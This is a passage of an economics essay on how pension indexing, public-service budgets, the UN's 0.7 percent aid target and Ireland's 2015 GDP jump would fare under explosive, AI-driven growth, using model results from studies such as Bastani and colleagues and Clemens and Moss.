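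### An explosive boom in the Italian system

The gap would take years to appear. In a simplified version of the Italian system, everyone earns the same wage, works for forty years and then draws a pension for twenty. Every generation is the same size, and prices are constant. Before the boom, GDP and wages both grow by 1.5 percent a year, and contributions exactly cover pensions. Then GDP starts to grow by 30 percent a year and wages by 10 percent.

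| Year of the boom | Return on accounts | New pension as a share of the current wage | Pension costs as a share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 76% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 68% | 85% |
| 5 | 23.7% | 84% | 72% |
| 10 | 30% | 182% | 80% |
| 15 | 30% | 379% | 137% |
| 20 | 30% | 760% | 272% |

For the first two years, the five-year average keeps the return below wage growth, so new pensions fall relative to wages. From the third year, the return exceeds wage growth, and by the tenth, a new retiree's pension is almost twice a worker's wage.

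Yet the system runs a surplus for twelve years. Existing pensions rise only with prices, while contributions grow by 10 percent a year, and the new, larger pensions take time to outweigh the old ones. A finance minister who looked only at the cash balance could conclude that the boom had solved Italy's pension problem. The deficit appears in year 13 and grows quickly. By year 20, pensions cost 90 percent of all wages, or 2.7 times what contributions bring in.

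The country could still pay by taxing capital income. If wages were 60 percent of GDP at the start, pensions would cost about 2 percent of GDP in year 20, a tenth of their initial share. Italy already funds its pensions partly from general taxes. The OECD puts its public pension spending at about 16 percent of GDP, and contributions cover at most three quarters of that.

The rule would also treat people of nearly the same age very differently. Someone who retires at the end of year 6 gets a pension 29 percent higher than someone with an equally long career who retired a year earlier, although wages rose by only 10 percent in between. The gap is permanent because both pensions then follow prices. Averaging makes the losses of the earliest retirees worse. Over the first five years of the boom, GDP multiplies by 3.7, but a balance from before the boom multiplies by only 1.8. People who retire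 early in the boom never recover the difference, while those who work long enough do, because the average remains high for several years after growth slows.

A second GDP peg in Italian law could hurt young workers. In 2023, people who had started work after 1995 could retire at the normal age of 67 only if their pension reached about 755 euros a month, and this threshold rose with the same five-year average of GDP. In a long boom, their contributions would grow only with wages. Among people who worked their whole careers during the boom, each birth year's pensions would be about 15 percent smaller relative to the threshold than the previous year's, so more and more people would have to keep working past 67. Parliament has since lowered the threshold from 1.5 times the old-age allowance, a benefit for older people on low incomes, to the amount of the allowance itself.

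### Sweden's automatic brake

Sweden also has notional accounts, but they earn the growth rate of average income per earner. Pensions in payment rise at the same rate minus 1.6 percentage points, because Swedish pensions, like Italian ones, include some expected growth from the start. If GDP grew by 30 percent a year and wages by 10 percent, Swedish accounts would earn about 10 percent and existing pensions would rise by about 8 percent. Pensioners would roughly keep pace with workers but not with the economy, and the pension system would stay close to balance.

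Average income does not reflect the number of earners, so Sweden needs a further rule. Each year the pension agency calculates a balance ratio:

(contribution asset + buffer fund) / pension liability

The pension liability is everything the system owes workers and pensioners. The buffer fund is a reserve invested in shares and bonds. The contribution asset is a year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying money in and drawing it out, which is a little over thirty years. If the ratio falls below 1, the agency multiplies the income index by it, which reduces both the return on accounts and the increase in pensions. When the ratio recovers, faster increases bring pensions back to their original path.

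The brake first took effect in 2010, after the financial crisis had reduced the value of the buffer fund. The ratio would have been 0.967, but in 2009 Parliament decided to value the fund at a three-year average, which raised it to 0.983. The income index rose by 0.3 percent, so the change in pensions was

1.003 × 0.983/1.016 − 1 = −3.0 percent

Pensions fell by another 4.3 percent in 2011 and, after two years of increases, by 2.7 percent in 2014. They returned to their original path in 2018. The brake worked, although politicians weakened it before its first use and then cut taxes on pensioners to soften the losses.

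If AI eliminated jobs, the brake would cut pensions. In an exactly balanced system with no reserve, losing a tenth of all jobs while average pay stayed the same would lower the ratio to 0.9 and pensions by 10 percent, even if GDP were exploding. Italy has no such brake. Nisticò and colleagues criticize its five-year average as too slow in a crisis and suggest further changes to make the system financially neutral. Crediting accounts with the growth of total contributions would remove the mismatch more directly. Poland and Latvia have based returns on the growth of total wages subject to contributions.

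### Caps and guarantees in Greece and Britain

Greece pegs pensions in payment partly to GDP, but its formula can only lower their real value or leave it unchanged. A 2016 law sets the annual increase at the average of real GDP growth and inflation, and caps it at inflation. If GDP grows by 30 percent and prices by 2 percent, the average is 16 percent but pensioners get 2 percent. If GDP does not grow and prices still rise by 2 percent, pensioners get 1 percent and lose purchasing power. An economy that alternated between these two years would double in size about every five years, while the real value of its pensions slowly fell. In January 2023 pensions rose by 7.75 percent, after prices had risen by more than 9 percent the year before.

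Britain's triple lock has the opposite problem, because it can raise pensions faster than wages. Since 2011 the basic state pension has usually risen each year by the highest of inflation, growth in average earnings and 2.5 percent. In a steady boom with wages growing by 10 percent a year, this would be the same as wage indexing, but erratic growth makes it more generous. Suppose that prices are constant and that average earnings fall by 10 percent one year and recover the next. Pensions rise by 2.5 percent and then by 11.1 percent, ending 14 percent higher while earnings are back where they started. Repeated swings would keep raising pensions relative to wages.

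Something similar happened after the pandemic, when measured earnings growth reached 8.3 percent in 2021, largely because people were returning to full pay from a government job-support program. The government suspended the earnings part of the lock for a year and raised pensions by 3.1 percent, in line with prices. In July 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, estimated that the triple lock would cost 15.5 billion pounds a year by 2029–30, about three times what was originally expected, mainly because inflation and earnings had been volatile.

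### A review triggered by the wage share

Lawmakers could also decide in advance when to reconsider the rules. Küsters and Kullas propose this for Germany in *Social Reforms in the AI Transformation* (Centre for European Policy, 2026). German social insurance depends heavily on wages and faces a shortfall of more than 50 billion euros in 2027. The law would require regular checks on whether AI was shifting labor's share of national income or the contribution base. If either passed a set threshold, a review would start automatically.

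German pensions follow wages rather than GDP, so a falling wage share would not inflate them as it would in Italy. The bigger danger for Germany is a shrinking number of contributors. A trigger of this kind would be especially useful in the Italian example, where no cash deficit appears for twelve years. A wage share of 60 percent would drop to 51 percent in the first year of the boom and 43 percent in the second. Parliament would then have about a decade to change the return on accounts before the deficit appeared.

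The trigger depends on good statistics. Küsters and Kullas expect AI to reduce hiring and entry-level jobs first, which ordinary labor market figures may not show. They therefore also propose separate national accounts for AI and early-warning indicators for wages and new hires in exposed occupations. Even with these, statisticians would struggle to prove that AI had caused a particular shift. A threshold that applied whatever the cause would be easier to enforce, and pensions financed from wages need attention whether or not AI is responsible.

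## Health care, education and cash benefits in the European Union

A pension is a sum of money, so its index determines what the pensioner can buy. A school or hospital spends its budget mainly on staff, so the amount of teaching or care it provides also depends on wages. A fixed share of GDP might or might not still make sense for such budgets in a boom, depending on how expensive services become and how much more of them people want as they get richer. Tax revenue would also have to keep pace with GDP.

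### Baumol's cost disease

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily, such as manufacturing, and activities where it hardly rises because the work is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor, however rich the country is. Larger classes would let each teacher teach more pupils, but parents worry when a class grows to 50. Factories and schools hire from the same labor market, so their wages rise together. If wages and productivity in manufacturing both rise by 2 percent a year, goods cost no more to make, while a lesson costs 2 percent more every year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

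Suppose an economy has 80 factory workers and 20 teachers, all paid the same wage, and no other costs. New methods then double each factory worker's output. Factories can pay twice as much without raising prices, and schools have to match them to keep their staff, so wages and GDP both double. A school budget that rises only with the price of goods now pays for 10 teachers, while a budget fixed at 20 percent of GDP still pays for all 20. For teaching to grow as fast as the output of goods, a third of all workers would have to be teachers, and schools would need a third of GDP.

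The GDP peg preserves the amount of teaching in this example because wages grow as fast as GDP. Baumol assumed that wages would keep up with productivity in manufacturing, and concluded that the cost of schools, police and hospitals would go on rising and that "there is nothing that can be done to stop it". If services also had to grow in step with goods, a growing share of the workforce would move into them and economic growth would tend to zero.

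AI could break the link between wages and GDP. If GDP grew by 30 percent a year and wages by 10 percent, a constant share of GDP would pay for 5.3 times as many staff after ten years. Services would become cheaper still if machines could teach pupils and treat patients. Baumol thought nothing could replace a physician's personal attention, even though medicine already used computers. The cost of public services depends more on whether that remains true than on which index is chosen.

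### How much health care a richer society wants

Even if services did not become more expensive, people might want to spend a larger share of a higher income on them. Hall and Jones argued in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that this is true of health, because a richer person gets little from a third car but values an extra year of life as much as ever. The United States spent 5.2 percent of its resources on health care in 1950 and 15.4 percent in 2000, an increase they consider a reasonable response to growth.

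In their basic model, a person's lifetime well-being is life expectancy multiplied by the value of a year, which depends on consumption. Income goes either to consumption or to health care, which lengthens life. The best share s for health satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η_h/η_c

where η_h is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1 percent, and η_c is the percentage by which the value of a year rises when consumption does. The best share rises with income if η_c falls faster than η_h.

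In their preferred version, the value of a year is b − 1/c, where c is consumption and b is a constant. If b is 5, a year is worth 4 when consumption is 1, 4.5 when it is 2 and 4.75 when it is 4. Each doubling of consumption adds less to a year's value, but an additional year adds the full value of a year. Measured in goods, the value of an additional year therefore rises from 4 times annual consumption to 9 times and then to 19 times.

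Hall and Jones fit a fuller model to American data and let income grow by 2.31 percent a year. In most versions, the best share for health exceeds 30 percent by 2050, and the full range is 23 to 45 percent. The result depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If the value of a year of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption, the best share slowly falls. The result also depends on how much medicine can lengthen life. For the oldest patients, Hall and Jones estimate that 1 percent more health inputs reduces mortality by only about 0.04 percent. If more money could no longer lengthen life, the share would stop rising.

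Evidence on actual spending points the other way. *Income and Health Spending* (Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2013) used the oil price swings of 1970 to 1990, which changed incomes much more in the oil-producing parts of the American South than elsewhere in the region. Hospital spending rose by about 0.7 percent for every 1 percent rise in income, with a confidence interval reaching up to 1.1 percent. At 0.7 percent, the share of income spent on health falls slightly as income rises. Even the upper figure would explain only half a percentage point of the 11-point rise in the American health share between 1960 and 2005.

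The two findings are compatible, because Hall and Jones calculate what would be best and Acemoglu and colleagues measure what people did under the American insurance system. Comparing local areas also misses new treatments that companies develop because the whole country, or the world, has become richer. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that this effect is large but cannot rule it out.

At ordinary growth rates, health spending's share of GDP changes slowly whether its income elasticity is 0.7, the central estimate, or 1.1, the upper one. If income rose tenfold, which takes less than nine years at 30 percent growth, a health share of 10 percent would fall to about 5 percent at 0.7 and rise to 13 or 14 percent at 1.1. Nobody has measured how spending responds to a change of that size, so there is no firm basis for choosing a permanent share in advance.

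### A model of AI and European budgets

In Europe, taxes pay for most health care and education, so a government also has to ask whether revenue will grow with GDP. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues write in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that, in their AI strategies, governments assume revenue will grow with GDP, although most rich countries tax labor more heavily than capital. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* how much this difference matters in the 27 countries of the European Union.

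The model has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers health, education, social work, defense and administration. Capital, meaning machines and software, can do some of each sector's tasks more cheaply than workers can, and AI increases the number of these tasks. In 2023, capital performed about 54 percent of tasks in the market sector and 22 percent in public services, measured by capital's share of each sector's income. A task costs 20 percent less when capital first takes it over from labor.

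Firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price. When AI takes over more tasks, they rent more capital, output rises and competition for workers pushes up wages. Public services rely more on workers than the rest of the economy does, so higher wages make them more expensive relative to other goods. This is Baumol's effect, and it appears even if AI takes over tasks equally fast in both sectors.

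The government's position follows from a budget identity. As a share of value added, which is roughly GDP before taxes on products, the deficit is

s_E − τ_L s_L − τ_K (1 − s_L) − τ_c (1 − s_E)

Here s_E is the share of public services in value added, which was 18.3 percent in 2023, and s_L is the labor share, 51.9 percent. The tax rates are 37.0 percent on labor income (τ_L) and 19.6 percent on both capital income (τ_K) and private consumption (τ_c). With these numbers, taxes raise about 45 percent of value added. Revenue not spent on public services pays for cash benefits and other spending, which Bastani and colleagues at first hold constant as a share of value added. They leave out interest on the public debt.

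In the benchmark scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services. The table shows the model's results under two policies, with the effects on the deficit in percentage points of value added. Under the first, public services grow as much as people would choose if they paid for them directly. Under the second, the government provides the same services as before, with the same number of school places and hospital treatments.

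| | Services follow demand | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +12.3% | +14.0% |
| Effect of spending on the deficit | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Effect of the tax base on the deficit | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |

If services follow demand, the deficit grows even though the economy is 12 percent larger. For comparison, the European Commission expects aging to add 1.2 percent of GDP to public spending between 2022 and 2070. If services stay frozen, the deficit shrinks, because the same services take up a smaller share of a larger economy. In American debt projections, too, growth helps the budget mainly when spending lags behind GDP.

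Services can expand by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, less than the 11.3 percent needed to meet demand. Their share of value added would then fall from 18.3 to 17.6 percent. By the model's equations, holding that share at 18.3 percent would let services grow by about 11 percent and would raise the deficit by about 0.8 points. A fixed share of GDP would therefore give people nearly all the services they want in this scenario, but existing taxes would not cover the cost.

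### Why the tax base matters more than the cost of services

In the benchmark, wages rise by only 2.8 percent and the relative cost of public services by 1.5 percent, too little for Baumol's effect to matter much. Most of the extra income goes to owners of capital, whose income grows by 23 percent if services follow demand. The labor share falls by about 4.5 points. Because capital is taxed at a lower rate, the government collects 17.4 cents less on each euro that shifts from labor to capital, and 4.5 × 0.174 gives the 0.79 points in the table. Tax revenue still grows by more than 10 percent, but value added grows faster.

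The gap between the tax rates on labor and capital also explains most of the variation among countries. If services follow demand, the deficit grows by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where labor's tax rate is 29 points higher than capital's, and by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is 7 points.

Automating public services faster does not reduce the deficit if governments expand services to meet demand. When capital takes over 5 percent of tasks in the market sector, the deficit grows by 0.83 points if public services do not automate at all and by 0.92 points if they automate equally fast. Automation makes services cheaper, but it also raises total income, which leads people to want more services. The additional income goes entirely to capital, so revenue falls further behind spending. AI that helps teachers and doctors work faster without replacing them would be better for the budget, because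 it would make services cheaper without shifting the tax base toward capital.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) shows that the most a government can raise from labor taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. The budget identity limits how much revenue the EU could lose this way. If labor income disappeared, tax rates stayed the same and governments collected 19.6 percent of all capital income, revenue would fall by 0.174 × 51.9, or about 9 percent of value added. If the income that replaced wages escaped tax altogether, the loss would be 19 percent of value added, slightly more than all public services cost today. New taxes on consumption or capital could make up for either loss.

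### Cash benefits and their index

Cash benefits, including pensions, cost 17.6 percent of the EU's value added in 2023. Holding them constant as a share of value added pegs them to GDP. Bastani and colleagues also calculate that, in the benchmark scenario with services that follow demand, the cost of benefits falls by 2.0 points of value added if benefits rise with prices and by 1.5 points if they rise with wages. Either saving is larger than the 0.87-point increase in the deficit, so the overall budget would improve.

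Wage indexing saves almost as much as price indexing because it ties benefits to the labor share. When that share falls from 51.9 to about 47.3 percent, benefits for a constant number of recipients fall in the same proportion, from 17.6 to about 16.1 percent of value added.

This improvement comes at the expense of people who receive pensions and other benefits, which fall 9 to 11 percent behind GDP. In effect, the government would use the savings to finance the growth of schools and hospitals. Actual savings would be smaller in a country like Italy, where new pensions follow GDP. Governments would also lose some of the income tax that recipients pay.

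Wage indexing is riskier if AI spreads faster than firms can add capital. When Bastani and colleagues hold the capital stock fixed, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages fall by 9 to 10 percent, while output barely changes. Wage-indexed benefits would fall equally, while price-indexed benefits would keep their value. Before counting any saving on benefits, the deficit would grow by 0.47 points if services followed demand and shrink by 0.34 points if services were frozen.

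### If foreigners own the machines

The estimates so far assume that Europeans own all the capital that AI adds, but foreign companies may own many of the systems that take over European jobs. If foreign investors finance all the new capital and governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit grows by 2.9 points of value added. European governments then collect no tax on the new capital income or on the consumption it funds.

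Freezing services would not prevent this, because the increase is about the same under both policies. Residents' income grows only through wages, so they want hardly any additional services and a freeze would save little. But a budget pegged to GDP would keep growing, because GDP includes the profits that foreign owners earn in the country.

The deficit grows much less if governments tax capital income in the country where firms use the capital, so that foreign owners pay too. It then grows by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 points when they stay frozen. Bastani and colleagues do not model how investors would respond to such a tax, and some might invest less.

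### From 12 percent growth to explosive growth

The benchmark describes a modest boom, in which output rises by 12 percent. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would do that in about five months. The largest increase in any scenario that Bastani and colleagues calculate is 41 percent, which would take such an economy about 16 months. They compare the economy only before and after automation, and do not say how long the change takes or what happens during it.

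The model assumes that everyone who loses a job to AI finds another one. Unemployment would reduce revenue from labor taxes and increase spending on benefits, so the model probably understates the pressure on budgets. It also assumes that demand for services rises only in proportion to income. If Hall and Jones are right about health, demand for health care would rise faster than income.

At explosive growth rates the cost of services could change far more than in the benchmark. The following illustration is not a result of Bastani and colleagues, but it uses their formula for demand. They set the elasticity of substitution between public services and private goods at 0.67, which means that people cut back on services only moderately when their relative cost rises. If that cost is multiplied by k, then

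new s/(1 − s) = old s/(1 − s) × k^0.33

where s is the share of services in value added. Starting from 18.3 percent, a tenfold rise in relative cost lifts the share to about 32 percent. A tenfold fall cuts it to about 10 percent. The cost could rise tenfold if people still did all the teaching and nursing and their wages grew by 10 percent a year relative to the price of goods for 24 years. It could fall tenfold if machines learned to do this work cheaply.

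The elasticity is the midpoint of the estimates that Francois and Keinsley (2023) consider their most reliable, which range from 0.60 to 0.74 and would put the share after a tenfold rise between 29 and 36 percent. The estimates cover 17 European countries between 1970 and 2018, when relative costs changed much less.

A rise of this size in the cost of services would strain budgets more than the loss of tax revenue as income shifts to capital. The increase from 18 to 32 percent would add about 17 percentage points of value added to the deficit, including lost consumption tax, while the shift to capital would add at most 9 points at present tax rates. Part of the 17 points would be recovered through labor tax if the services employed more people.

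If the cost of services rose tenfold, a budget fixed at 18.3 percent of value added would pay for a little more than half of the services people then wanted. If the cost fell tenfold, the budget would pay for almost twice as many as they then wanted. Indexing the budget to the price of goods would be much worse after a tenfold rise, because it would pay for only a tenth of the original services.

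## The target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid

Since 1970 the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their gross national income (GNI) in foreign aid. GNI is GDP plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. The two are nearly equal in most rich countries, though not in Ireland. Aid here means government grants, and the gift element of cheap loans, that promote the development of poorer countries. Unlike a school or hospital budget, aid goes to people in other economies, whose needs do not grow because the donor gets richer. The target is partly based on an estimate of those needs, even though it is set as a share of the donor's income.

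### From a shortage of capital to a share of income

In 1958 the World Council of Churches proposed that rich countries send at least 1 percent of their national income to poor ones, counting private investment as well as aid. In 1955 they had sent about half that. *Ghost of 0.7%* (Clemens and Moss 2005) suggests the Council simply chose a round number.

Economists then reached a similar figure by calculation. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Hollis Chenery assumed that a country's output grows in proportion to its capital. For example, a poor country that produces 100 million dollars a year and needs 4 dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output has 400 million dollars of capital. To grow by 5 percent, it must increase its capital by 5 percent, or 20 million dollars. If its residents save 15 million, the other 5 million has to come from abroad. For all developing countries together, Rosenstein-Rodan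 estimated a shortfall of 5.7 billion dollars a year in the early 1960s, and Chenery expected 10 to 17 billion by 1970. Rich countries' combined income was about a trillion dollars, so 10 billion was about 1 percent of it.

As a share of rich countries' income, the shortfall is

(Y_p/Y_r) × (k × g − s)

where Y_p and Y_r are the GDP of poor and rich countries, k is the capital needed per dollar of output, g is the growth rate that poor countries aim for and s is the share of GDP that they save. The result falls when rich countries outgrow poor ones, and also when poor countries save more.

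Governments cannot control private investment, so UN officials wanted a separate target for aid. Aid made up two thirds to three quarters of all capital going to poor countries, and in 1968 the officials suggested a target of 0.75 percent of national income. The OECD traces this figure to work by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. A year later a commission under Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, recommended 0.7 percent by 1975, or by 1980 at the latest. The president of the World Bank had set up the commission to revive support for aid, above all in the United States. Sartaj Aziz, who worked for the commission, told Clemens and Moss that the staff debated 0.70 and 0.75 and chose the lower figure as "simple, attainable and adequate".

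The UN General Assembly adopted the target in October 1970, in its *International Development Strategy for the Second United Nations Development Decade* (1970). The same resolution set goals for poor countries: growth of 6 percent a year, and savings of around 20 percent of output by 1980. If each extra dollar of output takes 3.5 dollars of capital, a typical assumption at the time, growth of 6 percent requires investment of 21 percent of output. Meeting the savings goal would have shrunk the gap between poor countries' savings and the investment they needed to 1 percent of their GDP within ten years, yet the aid target had no end point.

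The resolution also did not oblige any country to pay. Each rich country was to "exert its best efforts" to reach 0.7 percent. The notes to Britain's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* describe the resolution as having "committed" rich countries to the target, which is a common misreading. Clemens and Moss found that no government had promised in any UN forum to reach the target, and the United States refused from the start to accept a specific figure.

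### The original calculation with later data

Clemens and Moss repeated the calculation for 58 of the world's poorest countries, using World Bank data, a growth goal of 6 percent and 3.5 dollars of capital per dollar of output. The table's dollar amounts for 2003 follow from their figures.

| | 1963 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP of the poorest countries | $98.5 billion | $1,103 billion |
| Investment needed for 6% growth | $20.7 billion | $231.6 billion |
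| Domestic savings | $12.9 billion | $223.9 billion |
| Shortfall | $7.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
| GDP of rich countries | $1,226 billion | $28,370 billion |
| Shortfall as a share of rich countries' GDP | 0.64% | 0.03% |

The shortfall in dollars was almost the same in both years, but rich countries' GDP had grown 23-fold in current prices. By 2003 aid made up only about a third of the capital going to the poorest countries, so the aid they needed came to 0.01 percent of rich countries' GDP, a seventieth of the target. For developing countries as a whole, the shortfall had become a surplus because they saved more than the formula required them to invest.

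The exact result is sensitive to the assumed ratio of capital to output. With 4 dollars of capital per dollar of output, the poorest countries need aid of 0.05 percent, and with 3 dollars the figure is negative, but both are far below 0.7 percent. Muniz and Ferreira (2022), in *Is the 0.7% goal of ODA/GNI still adequate for the recipients?*, used data from 2014 to 2018 and again found no shortfall for developing countries as a group. West Africa still had a shortfall, but it was also well under 0.7 percent of donors' GDP.

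Clemens and Moss wanted to discredit the formula, and they do not conclude that 0.01 percent is the right amount of aid. If the formula were correct, giving the poorest countries 0.7 percent of rich countries' GDP in 2003 would have made their economies grow by 11 percent a year, faster than any developing country averaged between 1980 and 2003. They also cite the economist William Easterly, who calculated that by the same logic aid should have raised Zambia's income per person to 20,000 dollars, when it was actually about 600 dollars.

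Other definitions of need give much larger sums. In 2014 UN economists estimated how much more investment developing countries needed to meet the UN's goals for 2030. Muniz and Ferreira calculate that the part of this gap left to public money, including aid, equaled 3.4 percent of donors' GDP. Estimates of need thus run from below zero to almost five times the target, depending on the goal and the model, so they don't support 0.7 percent as the amount that poor countries require.

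### A measure of effort

The target may still be a good way to compare donors. In 2025 Germany and the United States each gave about 29 billion dollars, although the American economy is roughly six times as large. Even Clemens and Moss accept that aid as a share of income is a fair indicator of relative generosity. The Center for Global Development's *Should Theresa May Ditch the Aid Target?* (2017) concedes that the number is arbitrary but compares it to a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, which nobody would abolish just because 68 or 72 would work as well. It also says Britain's example helped push Germany to 0.7 percent. *Aid targets are aspirational* (Leigh and Glennie, 2013) proposes applying the target to every country, including the poorest, so that the world is no longer divided into donors and recipients.

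The argument from fairness supports equal percentages, but not any particular percentage. If every donor gave 0.1 percent, they would share the burden just as equally.

Aid can also be measured as a share of government spending, which Bhushan and Calleja compare with the usual ratio. An AI boom could make the two ratios diverge, because tax revenue may grow more slowly than national income. A government that collects 40 percent of national income and gives 0.7 percent of national income in aid spends 1.75 percent of its revenue on aid. If national income rose tenfold and revenue only fivefold, meeting the 0.7 percent target would take 3.5 percent of revenue.

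### Who pays

Few countries have ever met the target. Four did in 2025. Norway gave 1.03 percent of its income, Luxembourg 0.99, Sweden 0.85 and Denmark 0.72, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The 34 donors the OECD tracks gave 174.3 billion dollars, or 0.26 percent of their combined income. After inflation, that was 23.1 percent less than in 2024, the largest annual fall on record, while GDP grew by 1.7 percent. The United States cut its aid by 57 percent and accounted for three quarters of the fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut their aid. The OECD projects a further drop of 5.8 percent in 2026.

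Britain went further than most donors when Parliament made the target a legal duty in 2015. It gave 0.7 percent from 2013 to 2020. But a government that misses the target only has to explain itself to Parliament, and Prospect's *Foreign aid in numbers* notes that the act allows for economic and fiscal difficulties. The government cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021, citing the pandemic. In February 2025 it decided to cut aid to 0.3 percent by 2027 to pay for more defense, according to the UK government's *Statistics on International Development Provisional UK ODA Spend 2025*.

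British ministers promised in March 2026 to return to 0.7 percent ["when fiscal circumstances allow"](). In *UK aid spending to 2029*, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, Britain's aid watchdog, found no sign of planning for a return. It calculates that British aid will fall by 42 percent between 2023 and the 2027–28 financial year.

Italian pensioners can vote and have a legal claim to a pension that follows the formula, while people who depend on British aid have neither protection. No tax is set aside to meet the aid target, so aid competes with the rest of the budget every year. Governments have kept giving a fixed share of income under these conditions only where they wanted to give that much anyway.

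### After a tenfold rise in income

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates a cost that can be compared with 0.7 percent of rich countries' income if that income rose tenfold. The paper uses household surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people, defined as those living on less than 2.15 dollars a day in 2017 prices, adjusted for local purchasing power.

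*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that reducing extreme poverty in these countries from 13 percent of the population to 1 percent would cost 211 billion dollars a year. Governments would give cash to households that appear poor from visible signs, such as the materials of their houses. This would cost four times as much as it would if governments knew exactly how poor each household was, because some of the money would go to people who are not poor. Extending the estimate to the whole world raises it to 304 billion dollars a year.

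The table is an illustration in constant prices. It assumes that donors' income rises tenfold while the cost of ending extreme poverty stays the same.

| | Now | After a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' income | $67 trillion | $670 trillion |
| Aid at 0.26% of income | $174 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Aid at 0.7% of income | $469 billion | $4.7 trillion |
| Cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1% | $304 billion | $304 billion |
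| That cost as a share of donors' income | 0.45% | 0.045% |

Donors who met the target could already pay the full cost of targeted transfers to the poor. If their national income rose tenfold, 0.7 percent would cover that cost 15 times over, and even the present 0.26 percent would cover it almost six times. A higher poverty line of 3 dollars a day, in 2021 prices, raises the cost by 64 percent in the countries studied, a small increase relative to aid on this scale. Donors would not even need to identify the poor. A basic income at the 2.15-dollar line for everyone in the 34 countries would cost about 1.1 trillion dollars a year, less than aid at 0.26 percent would then provide.

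The cost would fall if poor countries shared in the boom, and rise if AI took over the work that produces their exports. Large transfers can also hurt a country's exporters by pushing up its exchange rate. The payments in the study average 16 percent of the recipient country's GDP, compared with 7 percent for present aid. Fifteen times as much would exceed the GDP of many recipients unless their own economies had grown.

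A lack of money may therefore not be the main obstacle. In a survey early in 2026, 73.5 percent of respondents in nine OECD countries said they would support rich countries giving 0.5 percent of GDP, which would cover the estimated cost. Their governments give about half that share. Although an explosive boom would make a small percentage sufficient, governments could still choose not to give it.

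### Money spent and results

A spending target also gives governments a reason to count more things as aid. The Center for Global Development's *Hitting 0.7 For 0.7's Sake* (2021) describes how, once the bill had government support in 2014, British ministries with little interest in development began to claim parts of the protected budget. These ministries had gained influence by the time the cuts came, and the essay predicts that the best development work will suffer most. Donors can also count some of the cost of housing refugees at home, which made up 13 percent of all aid in 2025. Explosive growth would strengthen this incentive, because an aid ministry would have to find good uses for 30 percent more money every year.

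The same objection applies to NATO's spending target. In June 2025 its members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense and security by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core military needs and up to 1.5 percent for related purposes such as infrastructure. The percentage does not measure whether an army has enough ammunition or trained soldiers. But a share of GDP makes more sense for defense than for extreme poverty, because the forces a country needs depend partly on what its rivals can afford. A fixed sum would leave NATO far behind if rivals' economies also grew tenfold, although 5 percent would pay for much more than the threat required if only NATO's economies grew.

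NATO's experience also shows that a target can work without a court to enforce it. Three members met the earlier goal of 2 percent in 2014, and by NATO's estimates all members did in 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and American pressure gave them strong reasons to spend more, but aid donors face no comparable threat if they fall short.

The 2021 essay proposes that governments legislate for outcomes instead of spending. They could keep the percentage to divide the cost. If donors agreed to reduce extreme poverty to 1 percent and split the cost in proportion to income, each would now pay about 0.45 percent of its income, and a tenth of that share if incomes rose tenfold. Cost estimates cannot settle whether poor countries are owed only this minimum or a share of the boom itself, which is a question of justice. The practical risk is that donors would have to agree repeatedly on how much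 is needed. The 2017 defense of the target argues that British aid would probably have been cut sooner without a fixed number in law.

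## Ireland, where GDP rose by a quarter in 2015

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) announced that real GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015, up from an earlier estimate of 7.8 percent and almost fast enough to count as explosive growth. According to the CSO's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), no OECD economy had ever reported such an increase, yet consumer spending rose by only 4.5 percent and employment by 2.6 percent. A later CSO series implies GDP growth of 25.2 percent for 2015. The government told the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2016), that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had verified the 2015 results. The jump resulted from applying the international rules for GDP after a few large companies moved their property.

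### How output moved to Ireland

Multinationals transferred patents, software and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries. Suppose a subsidiary owns the design of a device, pays a factory in China 40 euros to make one, and sells it in Germany for 100 euros. The device never passes through Ireland, but Ireland records an export of 100 euros and an import of 40, so Irish GDP rises by 60. Statisticians call this contract manufacturing, and the government's explanation to the Oireachtas (2016) listed it among the main causes of the jump. Aircraft leasing has a similar effect. A plane built in the United States and flown in Asia counts as part of Ireland's capital stock if an Irish company leases it out.

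Most of the profit goes to foreign owners. Gross national income (GNI) leaves that profit out, but it still rose by 13.7 percent in 2015 because of depreciation, the loss of value as an asset ages. Statisticians deduct depreciation from foreign owners' profit before subtracting that profit from GDP, so the depreciation stays in Irish GNI.

For example, a foreign-owned subsidiary earns 100 euros after paying staff and suppliers. Of that, 50 covers depreciation of its patents, 6 goes to corporation tax and 44 goes to the owners abroad. GDP rises by 100 and GNI by 56, but Ireland gains only the 6 euros in tax. *Global Firms in National Accounts* makes the same point in equations, where the resources available to residents are wages plus corporation tax, and these do not change merely because more foreign capital arrives.

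### Modified gross national income

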